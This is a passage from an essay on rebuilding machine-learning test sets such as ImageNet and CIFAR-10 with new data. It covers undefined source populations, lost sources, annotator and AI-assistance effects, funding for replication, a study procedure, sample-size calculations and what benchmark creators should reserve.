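Strictly speaking, no claim about future patients is ever validated, so being unvalidated in this sense is not enough reason to reject a model. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, consistent results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring. They advise measuring how much performance varies between places, testing a model locally before using it, and checking it regularly afterwards.

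They also question whether journals should require external validation in every paper that introduces a model, since authors could pick the one hospital where the model worked. Yu and colleagues, however, want developers of radiology algorithms to include an outside dataset. One outside test chosen by the developer is better than none, but it is weaker evidence than a test by people with no stake in the result. Independent researchers in Michigan, Houston and elsewhere exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first model. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025.

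## What makes new-data studies hard, and how to run one

A hospital that wants to test a sepsis model on new patients can use the patients it already has. Testing a classifier on a fresh sample from the population behind an old test set is harder, because someone first has to work out what that population was and then find new examples from it.

### Nobody defined the population

"A new sample from ImageNet" could mean several things, because ImageNet's images did not all come from one well-defined population. Its creators gathered the training images from several search engines, including Google, MSN and Yahoo, but took almost all the validation images from Flickr. They also updated the validation and test sets in several years of the annual competition. Recht and colleagues chose to match the validation set, partly because that set came from one searchable source.

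The class definitions were also loose. Workers asked to pick out pictures of a "nail", meaning the metal fastener, often confused it with a fingernail.

Without a definition, the old examples are the best guide. When Recht and colleagues reviewed each class, their screen showed ten candidates next to ten randomly chosen old images, which helped them notice differences such as too many shark statues. But reviewers could miss subtler differences, such as objects that are slightly smaller on average, and these could still lower accuracy.

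### Unrecorded labelling decisions

ImageNet's creators used an algorithm to decide how many workers had to agree on an image in each class. Jia Deng, one of the creators, describes the algorithm in his doctoral thesis but leaves out details such as how many images went into the calculation. Recht and colleagues point out that even the exact thresholds might not have helped, because new workers would vote differently.

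Publishing the instructions, the code and every vote would help, but it would still miss some decisions, because people discover many of the rules only while labelling. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they thought they knew enough from earlier research to write reliable guidelines in advance. Their annotators then asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun, for example, and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team revised the guidelines repeatedly and is now rechecking finished images. A dated log of such questions, with the answers and example pictures, would be more useful to a later team than the final instructions alone.

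### Sources that disappear

CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, a collection that its creators took offline in 2020, asking everyone to delete their copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that the collection contained nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, as well as pornographic pictures of people who had not consented. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the creators blamed the automated collection procedure and said the images were too numerous and too small to check by eye. Researchers can no longer rebuild the CIFAR-10 test set as Recht and colleagues did without going against the creators' request.

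Flickr users can delete their photographs or make them private, so a search today for pictures uploaded in 2012 finds only those that are still public. These may differ from what a search in 2012 would have found.

Dataset creators can guard against losing the source by saving all the candidate images, along with the search terms and dates. But an automatic copy also preserves material that nobody should keep, as Tiny Images did. If the source is already gone, researchers can use a different one, as ImageNot did, but the result is then better evidence of how model designs rank than of the original accuracies.

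### The easy examples may be gone

Even if the source is still available, the original team may have taken the best examples. For one CIFAR-10 keyword, "alley cat", Recht and colleagues had to look carefully through every remaining picture in Tiny Images to find enough good ones.

Suppose a keyword has 300 usable pictures, 100 of them clear and 200 unclear. The original team takes 100, of which 80 are clear. Only 20 clear pictures remain, so a new set that is also 80% clear can have at most 25 images. A team that needs 50 has to accept a higher share of unclear ones. This is why Recht and colleagues kept their new sets small, at about 3% of the size of CIFAR-10 and less than 1% of the size of ImageNet.

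However, a small set gives less precise results. A team can find more pictures by searching a later period, but the world changes in the meantime. For ImageNet classes that were short of pictures, Recht and colleagues extended their search from one year to two.

### Different annotators, now with AI help

ImageNet's creators employed more than 49,000 workers from 167 countries, and nobody can assemble the same group again. Small changes in who does the work can make a large difference. Engstrom and colleagues' workers selected the old images much more often than Recht and colleagues' workers had. Engstrom and colleagues paid at least 20 cents per grid of pictures instead of 10, and they required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. They cite a study in which 2.6% of workers who met that requirement failed an attention test, compared with 33.9% of workers hired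 without it.

The best remedy is to have the same people label old and new images together, so that a careless or generous annotator affects both. This can't remove the effect of the original selection, because the old images have still passed an extra round of judgement.

AI tools complicate labelling further. Volkov and colleagues gave their annotators suggestions from several models. They report that, on a set of difficult images, annotators accepted or incorporated GPT-4o's answer about half the time when it disagreed with them. The suggestions catch mistakes but may also nudge annotators towards the models' answers, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. The resulting labels could favour classifiers that resemble those models.

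Mixing old and new images may not ensure that they are labeled the same way. An AI model may have seen the old images and their published labels during training, so it could recall those labels but would have to judge the new images afresh. Crowd workers could introduce the same problem by consulting a chatbot without telling anyone. Researchers can check for this by having supervised annotators label a random subset without AI, though this costs more and the annotators will miss some objects.

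### A new test set ages

Once researchers publish a new test set, others can tune their models on it, and language models may train on its questions. OpenAI, for example, recommended SWE-Bench Pro for less than a year. Keeping part of the new set private slows this down, but someone then has to store that part and run other people's models on it for years. Testing a commercial model also normally means sending the private questions to the company that owns it.

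### Money and credit

Annotation cost little in the ImageNet studies. Showing 208,145 candidate images to ten workers each, at 10 cents per grid, comes to about $5,000. Engstrom and colleagues' 40,000 completed grids cost between $8,000 and $9,200 at the rates they give. The researchers' time was probably worth far more, since Recht and colleagues checked 10,000 pictures over 33 rounds.

Researchers have traditionally received little credit for that time. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that reproducibility studies do badly by the field's usual standard of novelty, because they don't propose new designs or beat earlier scores. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018 as a small community experiment and became an official track of the NeurIPS conference in 2026. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal TMLR. The track's topics include replicating published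 claims and testing whether they generalise.

A rebuilt test set is also a new dataset, so its creators can also submit it to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets. That track welcomes audits, reproductions and negative results, and NeurIPS tells authors that they need not introduce a new model or outperform earlier work. The reproducibility track's first papers are due to appear at the conference that opens on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether the track will lead to more studies with new data. Both tracks also accept work that needs no new data, which is usually cheaper.

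Biomedicine has gone further in paying for replications. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered $50,000 per study in a programme where contract laboratories do the work and applicants can propose as many experiments as one laboratory can finish in a year. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* criticises the programme because the sum may be too low and apparently only the original researchers could apply. NIH has since launched a broader replication initiative (NIH, 2026), and in May 2026 it announced the winners of a prize for replication work. A similar scheme for machine learning would do more good if it paid people to test other researchers' classifiers.

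### A procedure for a new-data study

The following steps combine the methods that worked in earlier studies with safeguards against their mistakes.

1. Freeze the models. Save the weights and the code that prepares the inputs, and confirm that each model still gets its published score on the old test set. Outsiders can't freeze a commercial model, so for those, record the version and date and finish testing quickly.
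2. Write the protocol and the success criterion before collecting anything. For example, success might mean that the newer model's lead is significantly above zero and at least half as large as before. SCORE's replication rates depended heavily on the criterion, so a team that chooses afterwards can pick its answer. The protocol should also say when to stop collecting and whose labels to discard. Engstrom and colleagues dropped about 10% of their annotations under such a rule and report that this slightly widened the gap between old and new images.
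3. Relabel old and new examples together, without showing which is which. Recht and colleagues disguised the images' web addresses and resized the new pictures to match the old ones. Each of Engstrom and colleagues' grids contained ten old images, ten new ones, 22 other Flickr pictures and six from the wrong class to catch careless workers. They collected the answers on four dates within a week.
4. Divide each example's votes at random into two groups. Use one group to match new examples to old ones and the other to check the match. If the second group selects the new examples less often than the old ones, the matching has probably favoured lucky votes. The check can reveal this bias but doesn't remove it, so the team may need more votes or a statistical correction.
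5. Finish the test set before running any classifier on it, as Recht and colleagues did, and save every revision to check later whether the editing changed accuracy.
6. Test many models of different ages and types. Include simple methods that few people have tuned and, if possible, models that never trained on the original dataset. A drop that affects all of them is more likely to come from harder examples than from reuse of the old test set.
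7. Report each model's accuracy on both sets, and the differences between models on the same examples.
8. Publish a random part of the new set and hold back the rest. If models later do better on the public part by more than chance allows, harder examples can't be the reason.

### How many examples?

Suppose two classifiers have population accuracies of 91% and 89%, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of finding the difference statistically significant. This chance is called the power of the study.

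By the usual 5% standard, a measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of studies to pass that mark, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The true difference must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most

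0.02 / 2.8 = 0.00714

If each model has its own n examples, the variances of the two scores add together:

standard error = √( (0.91 × 0.09 + 0.89 × 0.11) / n ) = √( 0.1798 / n )

Setting this equal to 0.00714 gives n = 0.1798 / 0.00714², or about 3,500 examples for each model and 7,000 in all.

Researchers can instead test both models on the same examples. Suppose exactly one model is right on 8% of them. For the better model to lead by two points, it must be the right one on 5% of the examples and the weaker model on 3%. Score each example +1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the weaker one is, and 0 otherwise. The scores average 0.02 and their squares average 0.08, so their variance is 0.08 − 0.02², or 0.0796. The same calculation now gives n = 0.0796 / 0.00714², or about 1,600 examples, shared by both models.

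| Lead to detect | Shared examples, models disagree on 4% | Shared examples, models disagree on 8% | Separate examples, for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 800 | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 3,100 | 6,300 | 14,100 |
| 0.5 points | 12,500 | 25,100 | 56,400 |

Researchers can estimate how often the two models disagree by running both on the old test set. The models may disagree more on the new set if its examples are harder, so researchers should plan for a higher rate. Comparing ten pairs of models with a Bonferroni correction takes about 70% more examples than comparing one pair. If half of the new set stays hidden, each half needs the full number of examples.

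The rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set has 2,021 images, enough to reliably detect a lead of about 1.8 points if two classifiers disagree on 8% of them. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, enough to detect a lead of about 1.1 points if the classifiers disagree on 15% of them, the average that Mania and colleagues found on the original images. Neither set is large enough to reliably show whether a new method beats an old one by a few tenths of a point.

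Measuring the drop in one model's accuracy between the old and new test sets means comparing results on separate examples, so it doesn't benefit from this saving. But only the new examples have to be collected. With an old test set of 10,000, about 2,300 new examples are enough to detect a fall from 91% to 89%.

All these figures account only for chance in drawing the examples. A larger sample can't correct for harder pictures or worse labels. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent, so 2,000 digits from 20 writers would give a less precise estimate than 2,000 digits from 2,000 writers.

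### What to reserve when creating a benchmark

Much of this work would be unnecessary if dataset creators had kept extra test data, such as the 50,000 MNIST test digits that were lost. Recht and colleagues recommend a "super hold-out", an additional test set that stays hidden for several years. The creators should split it off at random after labelling, so that the public and hidden parts have the same sources and annotators.

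| What to keep | What a later team can do with it |
|---|---|
| A random hidden part of the labelled test set | Measure the adaptivity gap without a distribution gap |
| The unused candidates, with search terms and dates | Draw more examples from the same source |
| Every annotator's votes, with the date, pay and hiring rules | Apply the original standard for accepting an example |
| A standard set of examples for all annotators to label | Compare new annotators with the original ones |
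| The code for collecting and labelling, with a log of decisions | Repeat steps that the paper doesn't describe |

The hidden part has to be fairly large. If the public test set has 10,000 examples and a classifier scores about 90%, detecting a two-point inflation in that score takes about 2,300 hidden examples, and detecting a one-point inflation takes more than 20,000. The creators can divide the hidden part into several sealed portions and open one every few years without exposing the others, but each portion must be large enough to be useful by itself.

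Some of the other records are becoming easier to keep. NeurIPS now expects new datasets to remain available long-term on a suitable hosting site, and requires a description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. These rules apply only to published data, so the creators still have to find a safe place for the hidden part and somebody to look after it.

If a team seals a set of photographs in 2026, researchers can use them in 2036 to test whether a decade of tuning has inflated the scores. The test won't measure how well a classifier handles photographs from 2036, because the sealed ones still show the world of 2026.
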